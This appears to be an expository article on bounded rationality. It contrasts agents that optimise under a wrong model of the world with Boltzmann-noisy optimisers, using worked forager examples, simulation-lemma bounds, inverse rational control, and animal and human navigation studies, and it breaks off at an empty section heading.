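# Bounded rationality as optimising under a wrong model of the world

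## Optimal, rational and noisy behaviour

Bounded rationality covers theories of decision-making in which a person, an animal or a machine falls short of the best possible choice because of some limit on what it knows or can work out. One such theory attributes the shortfall to false assumptions about the world. The decision-maker picks the action that would be best if its assumptions were true. For example, a driver who thinks that a closed bridge is open may plan a flawless route across it. Neuroscientists have proposed this as a reason why animals in laboratory tasks miss rewards within their reach. The theory also matters to researchers who try to infer what people want from what they do, because a researcher who ignored the driver's false belief might conclude that the driver wanted to end up at a barrier.

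There are two rival explanations for such failures. In theories of noisy choice, the decision-maker knows how the world works but chooses with random error, taking better actions more often than worse ones. In theories of limited computation, it lacks the time or processing power to find the best action and does as well as it can within those limits. Any of these theories can explain a single bad decision, so telling them apart requires many decisions and exact definitions.

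### Best for the world and best for the model

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of reward, and *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The *expected value* of a policy is the total reward it earns, averaged over the ways events could turn out. In long tasks, theorists usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that still matter. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

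A policy's reward depends on how the world works. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, write φ for the true parameters of the world and θ for those the agent assumes. Their θ also includes how much the agent values each outcome. It is cleaner to keep goals separate and let θ stand only for the agent's *subjective model*: its assumptions about how the world works, what its observations mean and what its actions do.

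Let $V_\varphi(\pi)$ be the expected value of policy π in the real world, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ the value that the agent's model assigns to the same policy. The *optimal* policy $\pi_\varphi$ is the one with the highest $V_\varphi$. The *rational* policy $\pi_\theta$ is the one with the highest $V_\theta$. An agent that follows its rational policy has to live with the results in the real world, so the price of its mistake is

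$$L = V_\varphi(\pi_\varphi) - V_\varphi(\pi_\theta).$$

This loss is never negative, because no policy can do better in a world than the policy that is optimal for it. Kwon and colleagues call an agent's behaviour "rational but not optimal" when the agent optimises under a wrong model. Such an agent is a *wrong-model optimiser*. The term describes the agent's choices, whether or not the agent, which may be a monkey or a computer program, carries out any such calculation internally.

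An agent can be unsure about the state of the world without having a wrong model of it. A card player cannot see the other hands, but if she has the odds right and plays them well, she is optimal however often she loses. In tasks with hidden information, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and uses its model to update them after each observation. A false θ makes these probabilities inaccurate even when the agent calculates them correctly.

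An agent may also learn from experience, which can in principle move θ towards φ if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. A *misspecified* model is a set of hypotheses that omits the true one, so no amount of data can lead the agent to the truth.

Herbert Simon, who introduced the notion of bounded rationality, meant more by it than optimising under a wrong model. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, includes "limitations of both knowledge and computational capacity", whereas a wrong-model optimiser is limited only in knowledge. Usage varies elsewhere too. Kwon and colleagues list bounded rationality and a wrong internal model as separate causes of poor performance. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling investors, reserves "bounded" for people who make random errors and calls those who err systematically "biased". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality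 in AI*, surveyed the use of "rational agent" in artificial intelligence and found no unified definition.

### Noise and the Boltzmann rule

A *noisy optimiser* works from φ, the true parameters, and errs only in choosing. The commonest way to model people like this, according to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), is the *Boltzmann rule*, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

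$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V_\varphi(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V_\varphi(b)}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly choice depends on value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. In a three-action example in *Limited or Biased*, only the best action has much chance of being chosen at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes a perfect optimiser.

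The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their values). So only differences in value matter, and a mistake becomes exponentially rarer as the value it loses increases. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If a change of units doubles every value, halving β gives the same behaviour as before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents the random-utility models of marketing research as an alternative to this rule. In these models, the agent adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and then chooses the option with the highest total.

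When a task runs over many steps, an action's value depends on what it leads to. The standard recipe for computing it is the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where s is the current state, R the immediate reward, T(s′|s,a) the probability that action a leads to state s′, and Q(s,a) the value of taking action a now and choosing well ever after. *Human irrationality* (2021), which models people with various built-in flaws, alters one part of this recipe at a time. To make a person noisy, it replaces the maximum with a Boltzmann version. To make a person optimistic, or prone to an illusion of control, it leaves the maximum alone and distorts T. The equation thus shows where the two theories locate the fault: a noisy optimiser predicts correctly and chooses unreliably, while a wrong-model optimiser predicts wrongly and then chooses without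 error.

An agent can have a wrong model and also choose noisily. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that forages at two boxes in which food appears and disappears, and gave it wrong rates for both events. In one box, for instance, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed 0.2. The animal also chose by the Boltzmann rule, partly for a technical reason. An optimal policy jumps from one action to another as its parameters change, which leaves a fitting algorithm no gradient to follow, so Wu and colleagues smoothed the policy with a little noise.

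### A forager at one box

A stripped-down version of that task makes the difference between a wrong model and noise easy to compute. A forager stands at a single closed box and decides in advance to wait n minutes, from 1 to 6, before opening it. In each minute, food worth 10 arrives with chance p if it has not come already, and once there it stays. Each minute of waiting costs 1. The chance that the box is still empty after n minutes is (1−p)^n, so a wait of n minutes is worth

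$$V(n) = 10\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^n\bigr) - n.$$

Suppose the true p is 0.5. One forager believes it is 0.9 and chooses the best option given that belief. Another knows it is 0.5 and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

| Wait (minutes) | True value (p = 0.5) | Value if p were 0.9 | Noisy forager's chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.50 | 7.90 | 25% |
| 3 | 5.75 | 6.99 | 32% |
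| 4 | 5.38 | 6.00 | 22% |
| 5 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 11% |
| 6 | 3.84 | 4.00 | 5% |

The best wait is 3 minutes, worth 5.75. The mistaken forager calculates that a second minute would add only 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 in food and subtract 1 for waiting, so it opens the box after one minute. It expects 8 but gets 4, which is 1.75 less than the best wait is worth. This is a *systematic error* because the forager makes the same mistake, in the same direction, whenever the situation recurs.

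The noisy forager makes a *random error*, which varies each time the situation is repeated. It picks the best wait about 32% of the time and averages about 5.30, a loss of 0.45. Its errors do not quite cancel, and its average wait is 3.2 minutes, because the menu has three waits longer than the best one and only two shorter. Lowering β makes it do worse, but even with β at zero, when it chooses purely at random, it averages 4.86, well above the 4 that the mistaken forager gets.

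No β of zero or more gives an average reward below that floor. Under the Boltzmann rule, the rate at which average reward rises with β equals the variance of the values of the agent's choices. A variance cannot be negative, so average reward never falls as β rises. An average of 4 would need a negative β, which describes an agent that prefers worse actions, and such an agent would most often wait six minutes rather than one. Acting consistently on a wrong belief can earn less than choosing at random, so a noisy optimiser does not fit the mistaken forager well at any β.

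A wrong model can also do less harm than noise. A forager that believes p is 0.7 waits two minutes and loses only 0.25, less than the noisy one does. A forager that believes p is anywhere between about 0.33 and 0.58 waits exactly three minutes and loses nothing, because a wrong model does harm only when it changes the choice.

No belief about p makes it rational to wait five or six minutes, because a fifth minute adds at most about 0.82 in expected food, which is less than the forager loses by waiting. The noisy forager waits that long about 16% of the time. This contrast assumes that the forager can be wrong only about p. A forager that believed food never comes before the fifth minute would rationally wait five minutes. The more kinds of false belief a theorist allows, the less behaviour the wrong-model theory rules out.

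### How much a wrong model can cost

The forager's loss came directly from a formula. For an agent in a complicated world, it would be more useful to have an upper limit on the loss for a given limit on the model's error. The *simulation lemma* provides one. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning*, while studying how thoroughly a learning program must explore before its model of the world is reliable. They showed that if every reward and every transition probability in the model is close enough to the truth, then the return that the model predicts for a policy is close to the return that the policy earns. To keep the prediction within ε over T steps, in a world of N states where a policy can collect at most G in that time, the model's errors must be of the order of (ε/(NTG))² or smaller, so planning further ahead requires a more accurate model.

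Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form now in common use. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the most by which the model misjudges a reward, and ε_T the most by which its predictions for the next state differ from the truth, adding up the absolute differences over all states. (An ε_T of 0.02 means that the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states.) Then for any policy π

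$$|V_\varphi(\pi) - V_\theta(\pi)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This compares one policy in two worlds, the real one and the imagined one. The loss L compares two policies in the real world. Lobel and Parr get from one to the other by adding and subtracting the same terms:

$$L = \bigl[V_\varphi(\pi_\varphi) - V_\theta(\pi_\varphi)\bigr] + \bigl[V_\theta(\pi_\varphi) - V_\theta(\pi_\theta)\bigr] + \bigl[V_\theta(\pi_\theta) - V_\varphi(\pi_\theta)\bigr].$$

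The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π_θ is by definition the policy with the highest value under the agent's model. Each outer bracket is the difference between a policy's real value and its value under the model, and the lemma bounds both. So the loss is at most twice the lemma's bound.

For the mistaken forager, the brackets come to −1.24, −1.01 and +4.00, which add up to the loss of 1.75. The third is the gap between what the forager expects from its own plan and what it gets. The forager also overrates the three-minute wait, but by less.

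The bound grows with the square of the horizon because an error about transitions can affect all later rewards. Take a task of H steps without discounting. At each step the model can put at most ε_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place, and the misplaced probability can lose all the reward that remains. An error at the first step puts H−1 later rewards at risk, an error at the second puts H−2 at risk, and so on down to zero. These sum to H(H−1)/2, so the total loss is at most ε_T·H(H−1)/4. An error about rewards affects only the step where it occurs, adding at most ε_R, so the total from these errors grows only in proportion to H. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider errors about rewards a much milder problem.

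Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, gives the same reasoning as an exact identity. With P for the true transition probabilities and P̂ for the model's,

$$Q^\pi - \hat{Q}^\pi = \gamma\,(I-\gamma \hat{P}^\pi)^{-1}(P-\hat{P})\,V^\pi.$$

P − P̂ is the error in a single step, V^π is the future reward that depends on that step, and the inverse matrix adds up the errors over all future steps. V^π and the inverse matrix can each be as large as the effective horizon, so their product can be as large as the horizon squared.

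Taken literally, the squared bound soon becomes absurd. It lets a fresh slice of probability go astray at every step without asking how much is left, until more than all of it has gone. Lobel and Parr correct this by tracking the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. After t steps that share is at least (1−ε_T/2)^t, which shrinks towards zero but never passes it. Their bound is

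$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

and no tighter one is possible, since they also construct a pair of two-state worlds that differ in value by exactly this amount. Suppose that a model gets all the rewards right and puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. The two bounds then work out as follows.

| Effective horizon (also the most a policy can earn) | Squared bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the most a policy can earn |
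|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

A model error that hardly matters over ten steps can throw the predicted value off by half the total possible reward over a hundred. At a horizon of a thousand, the squared bound allows an error ten times larger than the largest possible reward, so it is uninformative. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the lemma's dependence on the horizon is tight. That is fair only while the model's error is small, since Lobel and Parr criticise the squared bound for being loose at long horizons.

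Even the tight bound gives only the loss in the worst world that fits the size of the error. Many wrong models cause no loss, as the forager with a belief of 0.55 shows. The bound also depends on the model's largest error in any situation, including situations the agent will never meet. Luo and colleagues give a version that uses the average error over the situations in which the agent gathered its data. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that gathered the data, and the squared horizon multiplies that term too. A model learned from old habits may therefore be very accurate about those habits and still mislead an agent that uses it to plan something new. Because errors matter more over long horizons, some programmers who train agents inside learned models run the model for fewer than ten steps at a time, Luo and colleagues report.

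## The case for agents that optimise a wrong model

In an earlier version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow argue that an animal can plan well and still bring false assumptions to a laboratory task, because the task is unlike the world in which its brain evolved. They point out that animals survive by doing well enough in competitive and changing surroundings, and that evolution has not tuned them to stable, narrow tasks. For example, Wu and colleagues think it natural for animals to assume that the food supply at a place changes over time, even when an experimenter keeps it constant. An animal with that assumption might keep returning to a box that rarely gives food, in case it had improved. This wastes effort in the experiment, but in the wild it would let the animal discover a new source of food.

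Kwon and colleagues therefore treat poor performance as a clue to what an animal assumes about the world. To use that clue, a researcher needs to know how an animal's model can be wrong and how to find the model that best fits its behaviour.

### How a model can differ from the world

The simplest error is a wrong number in a model that is otherwise right. Kwon and colleagues use a virtual-reality task called "catching fireflies", in which a person or monkey steers with a joystick towards a target that flashes on the ground and then vanishes. The moving texture of the ground gives a sense of speed, but there are no landmarks, so the subject has to keep track of its position by adding up its own movements. It earns a reward if it stops close enough to the hidden target. In a one-dimensional version, the agent cannot even see its own motion, and it updates its estimated position μ after each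 command a by

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + g\,a_t,$$

where g is the gain, or how far one unit of command moves it. Suppose the agent assumes a gain 25% higher than the real one. It will believe that it has travelled 10 metres when it has travelled 8, and it will stop short of every firefly by a fifth of the distance.

A pair of wrong numbers can push behaviour in different directions at different times. In the two-box task, the simulated animal of Wu and colleagues overestimates both how often food appears in the first box (0.2 per step instead of 0.15) and how often it disappears (0.1 instead of 0.05). Once the animal has opened the box, it knows that the box is empty. With r for the probability of appearing and d for the probability of disappearing, the chance that the box holds food n steps later is

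$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+d}\bigl(1-(1-r-d)^n\bigr).$$

| Steps since the animal opened the box | True chance of food | Chance according to the animal's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 8 | 62% | 63% |
| 12 | 70% | 66% |
| 20 | 74% | 67% |

For the first eight steps the animal is too optimistic, which tempts it to come back early. After that it is too pessimistic, and it undervalues a box it has left alone for a long time.

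An agent may also misjudge how far to trust its senses. Each box in this task displays one of five colours, which is a clue to whether there is food inside. The colours follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of weighted coin tosses. The chance of heads is 0.4 in one state of the box and 0.6 in the other. The animal assumes 0.42 and 0.66, which are further apart, so it thinks the colours are more informative than they are. If the five colours stand for zero to four heads, seeing either extreme colour should change the odds of food by a factor of about 5. The animal changes them by a factor of about 6 for one extreme and 8.5 for the other. It will therefore be too quick to open a box, or to give up on one, after seeing a single colour.

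Some models lack a variable that matters. Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, asked people to steer to fireflies while the behaviour of the joystick changed from trial to trial. On some trials it controlled speed almost directly, as in a car on a dry road. On others it mainly controlled acceleration, and steering was sluggish, as on ice. The time constant, τ, set how sluggish the steering was. A person whose model lacked τ would steer in the same way on every trial and travel too far when τ was large. To simulate this, the researchers took people's joystick movements from real trials and recalculated where they would have led under the time constants of other trials. People who steered in the dark on a moving platform, and so could only feel their motion, came much closer to this pattern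 than people who could see the ground move.

The same people may instead have had a variable for τ but a misleading *prior*, the set of probabilities an agent holds before it sees any evidence. Stavropoulos and colleagues favour this explanation. In their model, a person combines a prior about τ with evidence from the current trial, and both are bell curves over the logarithm of τ. If λ is the width of the prior divided by the width of the evidence curve, the evidence gets a weight of λ²/(1+λ²). The average λ was 0.30 in the dark and 1.02 with vision alone, which gives weights of about 8% and 51%. When the real τ rises fivefold, from 0.6 to 3 seconds, a person with the average λ raises their estimate by only 14% in the dark, but more than doubles it with vision. A sufficiently narrow prior therefore has the same effect as leaving τ out of the model.

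Even an optimal agent relies on a prior when evidence is poor, and the prior is wrong only if it does not match how often each value occurs. Since λ is a ratio, a low value could mean either a strong prior or weak evidence. A clearer case comes from *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity in prefrontal cortex of male macaques*, which cites evidence that people rely more on an expectation of slow movement when the ground offers few visual cues to speed. A traveller who moves faster than expected will underestimate the distance covered and overshoot the target.

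An agent's model also covers the agent itself. In the one-dimensional firefly task, each step adds a random disturbance with standard deviation σ₀, so the agent's position after n steps has a standard deviation of σ₀√n. Suppose σ₀ is 0.5, the firefly is 16 steps away and the agent must stop within 1 unit of it. The standard deviation on arrival is then 2, and the agent succeeds 38% of the time. If it assumes σ₀ is 0.25, it expects to succeed 68% of the time, so it will set out even when the penalty for the journey is half the reward, although it would do better to stay where it is. An agent that overestimates its noise ignores fireflies that are worth pursuing.

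People can also be wrong about their future choices. Someone who wrongly expects to work efficiently tomorrow leaves too much work for then. The simulated animal of Wu and colleagues avoids this error because it computes an action's value by averaging over its own noisy future choices. The corresponding equation in Kwon and colleagues takes the maximum instead, so the agent assumes it will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. If it chooses noisily, it has a wrong model of itself, similar to people's neglect of their own noise, which psychologists call noise blindness.

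### Why a different goal is not an error

The one-box forager of the earlier example opens its box after one minute because it believes that food arrives with probability 0.9 per minute. Another forager might know the true probability, 0.5, but hate waiting so much that each minute lowers its payoff by 3 instead of 1. It also opens the box after one minute, because a second minute would bring only 2.5 in expected food. An experimenter who subtracts 1 for each minute of waiting would give both foragers the same poor score, but the impatient forager has done as well as it can by its own standard. Learning the true probability would lead the mistaken forager to wait three minutes, while the impatient one already knows it and would not change its behaviour.

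An agent can be wrong about facts that concern reward. If a monkey expects a target to deliver more juice than it does, its subjective model contains an error of the kind the simulation lemma covers. How much the monkey wants the juice can't be an error of this kind, because the world contains no true value to compare it with. People and animals may also differ in what they try to achieve within a single task. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* studies a task that subjects can perform with more than one objective. The researchers first checked that they could recognise each objective in the behaviour of people told to pursue it. They then used the same signs to infer what the monkeys were trying to do.

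The inference must still include goals, because behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs. An experimenter who assumed both foragers had the same distaste for waiting would conclude that the impatient one had a false belief. Wu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their simulation, where a higher penalty for opening a box offsets the expectation of plentiful food.

### Inverse rational control

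*Inverse rational control* infers both an agent's model of the world and its goals from its behaviour. Earlier methods tended to infer only one of these. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows how the world works and infers its rewards, while inverse optimal control assumes the rewards and infers the agent's model. In inverse rational control, θ stands for the numbers that describe both the model and the rewards.

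The researcher first writes down a family of decision problems that have the same structure but different values of the parameters θ. Each problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the state of the world changes step by step in response to the agent's actions, and the agent observes that state only incompletely or with noise. In the firefly task, θ includes the joystick's gain and the amount of noise in the subject's movements. The true task is the member of the family with parameters φ, and a subject with a wrong model behaves as though it faced a different member.

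For each θ, the researcher must then work out what the agent would believe. The belief $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent gives to state s at time t. After taking action a and receiving observation o, a rational agent updates it to

$$b_t(s') = \frac{1}{Z}\,O(o\,|\,s';\theta)\int T(s'\,|\,s,a;\theta)\,b_{t-1}(s)\,ds.$$

The integral is the agent's prediction of where its action has taken it, given where it thought it was. O is the probability of the observation in each possible state, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A false θ can distort the belief through either T or O.

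In most continuous tasks, this integral is too hard to compute exactly, so Kwon and colleagues use an *extended Kalman filter*, which represents the belief as a bell curve around a best guess and treats curved dynamics as straight lines near that guess. They checked it against particle filters, which can represent beliefs of any shape, and found the approximation reasonable for the firefly task.

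Calculating the agent's best policy separately for every θ would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues train one pair of neural networks for the whole family. The *actor* takes a belief and a value of θ and outputs an action. The *critic* takes the same inputs and the action, and estimates how much reward will follow. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a new θ and simulates a world in which that θ is true. The rewards in that world improve the critic's estimates, which in turn improve the actor. After enough episodes, the actor can produce a nearly optimal action for any θ in the range. In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Pitkow describes the result as a family of artificial agents, each with a policy that is optimal for a different world. The researcher gives all of them the animal's task and looks for the one that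 behaves most like the animal.

That search is a problem of *maximum likelihood*: the researcher wants the θ under which the recorded actions were most probable. In the two-box task the experimenter can see the colours that the animal saw. In the firefly task the experimenter knows where the subject was and what it did, but the noise in its perception arose inside its own nervous system. The method deals with this by averaging over many possible histories of perception. Starting from a guess at θ, it draws 50 sequences of observations that are consistent with the record and computes the beliefs that each would have produced. It then adjusts θ to increase

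$$\sum_{l=1}^{50}\sum_{t}\Bigl[\ln O\bigl(o_t^{(l)}\,|\,s_t;\theta\bigr) + \ln \pi\bigl(a_t\,|\,b_t^{(l)};\theta\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term measures how probable the imagined observations were, given the subject's real position. The second measures how probable the subject's action was, given the belief that those observations led to. The true dynamics of the world drop out of the formula because they depend on φ, not on θ. The program then draws new sequences using the improved guess and repeats the process until θ settles. θ may settle on a value that is better than nearby values but not the best overall, a risk Wu and colleagues acknowledge for their version. Along with θ, the researcher gets an estimate of what the subject believed at each moment.

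### Tests on simulated agents, monkeys and people

The first tests used simulated agents, so the researchers knew the true θ. Wu and colleagues observed their mistaken forager for 5,000 time steps and recovered parameters close to the true ones. They then built a second forager from the estimates. It chose each action about as often as the original, divided its time between places in similar proportions and waited about as long between openings. The earlier version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues reports that in the one-dimensional firefly task the true parameters almost always fell within the 95% confidence intervals. For the full task, Kwon and colleagues used 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 recorded moments each, and again recovered values close to the true ones. This is a realistic amount of data, since experimental subjects repeat the task hundreds of times.

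In all these tests, the simulated agent belonged to the family that the program searched. The tests therefore show that the method finds the right model when the theory is true, but they don't show whether the theory is true of animals. Kwon and colleagues did not compare their method with others because, they said, none existed for tasks with continuous states and actions. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suggested a comparison on simpler tasks and called the paper borderline without results on real data.

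Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, then looked for an agent's inferred beliefs in its neural activity. In an abstract for a talk on this work, Pitkow describes training an artificial neural network to forage, inferring its beliefs from its behaviour and then finding the properties of the network that implemented them. Although the agent is still artificial, this is a harder test than the earlier simulations because training shaped its beliefs, rather than a programmer specifying them.

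Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, has since applied the method to real monkeys and reports that the fitted model captured their behaviour. When the joystick behaved unexpectedly, the monkeys changed how much weight they gave to what they saw. They also valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. Only the change in weight concerns the monkeys' model of the world, because the preference for targets straight ahead is part of their goals, not their beliefs.

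Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to people in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, comparing 14 autistic participants with 25 non-autistic ones. The autistic participants took more curved paths to the fireflies and accelerated faster at the start. In the fitted models, these differences came mainly from a different assumption about how far the joystick turns the subject, with smaller contributions from the assumed noise in turning and a lower subjective cost of moving the joystick. The explanation therefore combines a difference in beliefs with a difference in goals.

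The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the summary suggests. The two groups differed on each parameter by less than the uncertainty of the estimates. Chen and colleagues could separate them better only by combining all the parameters, using a standard algorithm that finds the combination that best divides two groups. With 39 people and about ten parameters, such an algorithm will find some separation by chance, and they report no test on people whose data were not used to fit it. They also don't test whether a model with accurate beliefs and more noise would fit as well. The study does show that the method can reproduce how real people steer.

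*Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, by Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, supports part of the theory, although the experiment had a different aim. Monkeys moved freely between sources of food while the researchers recorded activity in their prefrontal cortex. The animals decided when and where to forage according to whether the rewards they predicted had arrived. This behaviour requires some model of the world, as the theory of Kwon and colleagues assumes, but an optimal forager would also make predictions.

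### What mistakes can reveal

The wrong-model view is attractive mainly because it makes errors informative. A researcher who treats an animal as a noisy optimiser learns one number, β, from its mistakes, while one who thinks it has a wrong model can use their direction and timing to identify the false assumption. Stavropoulos and colleagues, for instance, found that people travelled further when steering was sluggish. They considered growing uncertainty about position as an explanation, but that would have made people stop short. A mistaken estimate of τ accounts for the direction of the error. When the researchers replaced the true τ with their fitted estimates, the places where people would have believed they had stopped no longer varied with τ. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimates were chosen to make these imagined errors as small as possible, but removing the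 pattern took only two adjustable numbers for each person and sensory condition.

Kwon and colleagues extend the point to self-driving cars, which have trouble predicting what people will do. They write that some human behaviour is unpredictable, but some may only look that way to an observer who does not know the reasoning behind it.

A belief also carries over from one task to another. Suppose an observer has learned that the one-box forager believes food arrives with probability 0.9 per minute, and the penalty for waiting then falls from 1 to 0.5 a minute. The forager expects a second minute to add 0.9 in food and a third to add only 0.09, so the observer can predict that it will now wait two minutes, although the best wait is four. A noisy optimiser fitted to the forager's old behaviour gives every wait from one to six minutes the same probability, because its best-fitting β is zero if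 negative values are ruled out.

Such predictions are only as accurate as the inferred belief. A forager that thinks food arrives with probability 0.11 would also have opened the box after one minute, because it would have expected too little from waiting a second minute. But with a smaller penalty for waiting, it would wait all six minutes. The new task therefore distinguishes an optimist from a pessimist that behaved the same way in the old one.

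Knowing which belief is false also makes it easier for an observer to help. Advice about the true arrival rate would help the mistaken forager, but the impatient forager would have no use for it, and the noisy one would still make random errors. A machine can sometimes compensate for a person's false belief without changing it, as researchers have tried to do for players of the computer game Lunar Lander.

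The approach also helps neuroscientists, because an estimate of what an animal believed at each moment gives them something specific to look for in its brain. If brain activity followed the inferred beliefs more closely than it followed the true state of the world, this would be evidence for the theory beyond the behaviour used to fit it. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* works in the other direction, inferring monkeys' internal models from activity in the motor cortex.

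The flexibility that makes these explanations possible is also a weakness. When an animal seems to act without good reason, Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt, "it could be just that we didn't find the right reason." A researcher who always assumes this will never find an irrational animal, because they can nearly always add another false belief to explain its behaviour. The complete class theorem in statistics implies that some prior will rationalise almost any sensible decision rule. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow concede in the earlier version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues that a model can fit an animal's behaviour even if the animal is outside the family of agents they consider. They suggest adding false assumptions to the family where necessary, although a larger family is harder to compute with and to interpret. The theory makes firm predictions only when the researcher sets the list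 of possible errors in advance.

### The noise that remains

Researchers who fit wrong-model optimisers usually let them be noisy as well, because a policy that always picks the best action gives zero probability to every other action. Without noise, a single slip of a monkey's hand would rule out every θ if no hidden observation could explain the movement.

The allowance for randomness need not be small. Wu and colleagues' forager chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 0.2, or a β of 5. They describe its behaviour as approximately optimal under its own model. Yet each step of travel in their task carries a penalty of 0.2, and at this β the forager picks an action that is worse by 0.2 about 37% as often as the best one. Wu and colleagues also let its beliefs drift at random between neighbouring values. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous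 psychophysics* describes a related method for tasks in which people follow a moving target. It also estimates both how much a person's actions vary and how the person's model differs from the experiment.

Variable behaviour does not prove that an agent chooses at random, because some of the variation may come from its senses. In the firefly task of Kwon and colleagues, a subject can face the same target twice, perceive its own motion slightly differently each time and stop in two different places. The experimenter sees this as random error, but the subject may have chosen the best action for its belief both times, and its model may have been perfectly accurate.

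The two theories differ on how much of an agent's error each source explains. A direct test would be to fit two models to the same subject, one with the true φ and noise, the other with an inferred θ and noise, and compare their predictions on trials not used in the fitting. Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a comparison. The steering experiment of Stavropoulos and colleagues gives rough proportions for one task. They measured how far each person's stopping distance departed from that person's usual response to a target at that distance. The average correlation between these departures and the time constant was 0.52 in the dark and 0.36 with vision alone. Squaring the correlations suggests that people's failure to adjust to τ accounted for roughly 27% of the remaining variation in the dark and 13% with vision. The rest could come from noise in perception or choice,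 or from false beliefs about something other than τ.

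## The case for agents that optimise with noise

A defender of noisy choice can accept that people and animals hold false beliefs, but an observer seldom knows which of their beliefs are false. A robot that meets a stranger in a corridor has no time to work out the stranger's model of the world, but it can guess that the stranger will probably take a short route. The Boltzmann rule turns that guess into exact probabilities, using only the values of the options and one number, β. The rule also follows from simple assumptions about choice.

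### Two derivations of the Boltzmann rule

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959. As Rodríguez explains in notes on statistical models of choice, Luce required that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on which other options are available. The noisy forager in the earlier example waits three minutes about 1.28 times as often as it waits two. Under Luce's axiom, it would keep that ratio if an experimenter removed the other four waits.

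Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the remaining steps, with the added assumption that the ratio depends only on the difference between the two values. Let ψ(d) be the ratio when one option is worth d more than another. Given three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

$$\psi(d_1+d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2).$$

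If an advantage of 1 makes an option twice as popular, an advantage of 2 must make it four times as popular, and an advantage of 3 eight times. As long as better options are more popular, only an exponential function has this property, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, many other rules would satisfy the axiom.

Economists reach the same formula by a different route, which McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, developed for data on people's choices. It starts from a random-utility model, in which a person picks the highest total of value and random disturbance. Suppose the disturbances are independent and follow an *extreme-value distribution*, in which the chance of a disturbance below x is exp(−e^(−βx)). This is a lopsided hump with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. The chance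 that every option's total falls below some level u is then

$$\prod_b \exp\bigl(-e^{-\beta(u-V_b)}\bigr) = \exp\Bigl(-e^{-\beta u}\sum_b e^{\beta V_b}\Bigr).$$

Differentiating by u gives the probability that the highest total lies near u. The result is a sum with one term per option, each proportional to that option's exp(βV). So wherever the highest total lies, it belongs to option a with probability exp(βV_a) divided by the sum of exp(βV) over all options. This is the Boltzmann rule. Pitis cites Yellott's proof of the converse, that if the disturbances are independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options, no other distribution satisfies Luce's axiom.

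A disturbance in a random-utility model can be an error by the person choosing, a passing mood, or some merit of the option that the observer failed to record. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the person is a noisy optimiser in the sense used here only if the disturbance is an error.

### Costly errors and high stakes

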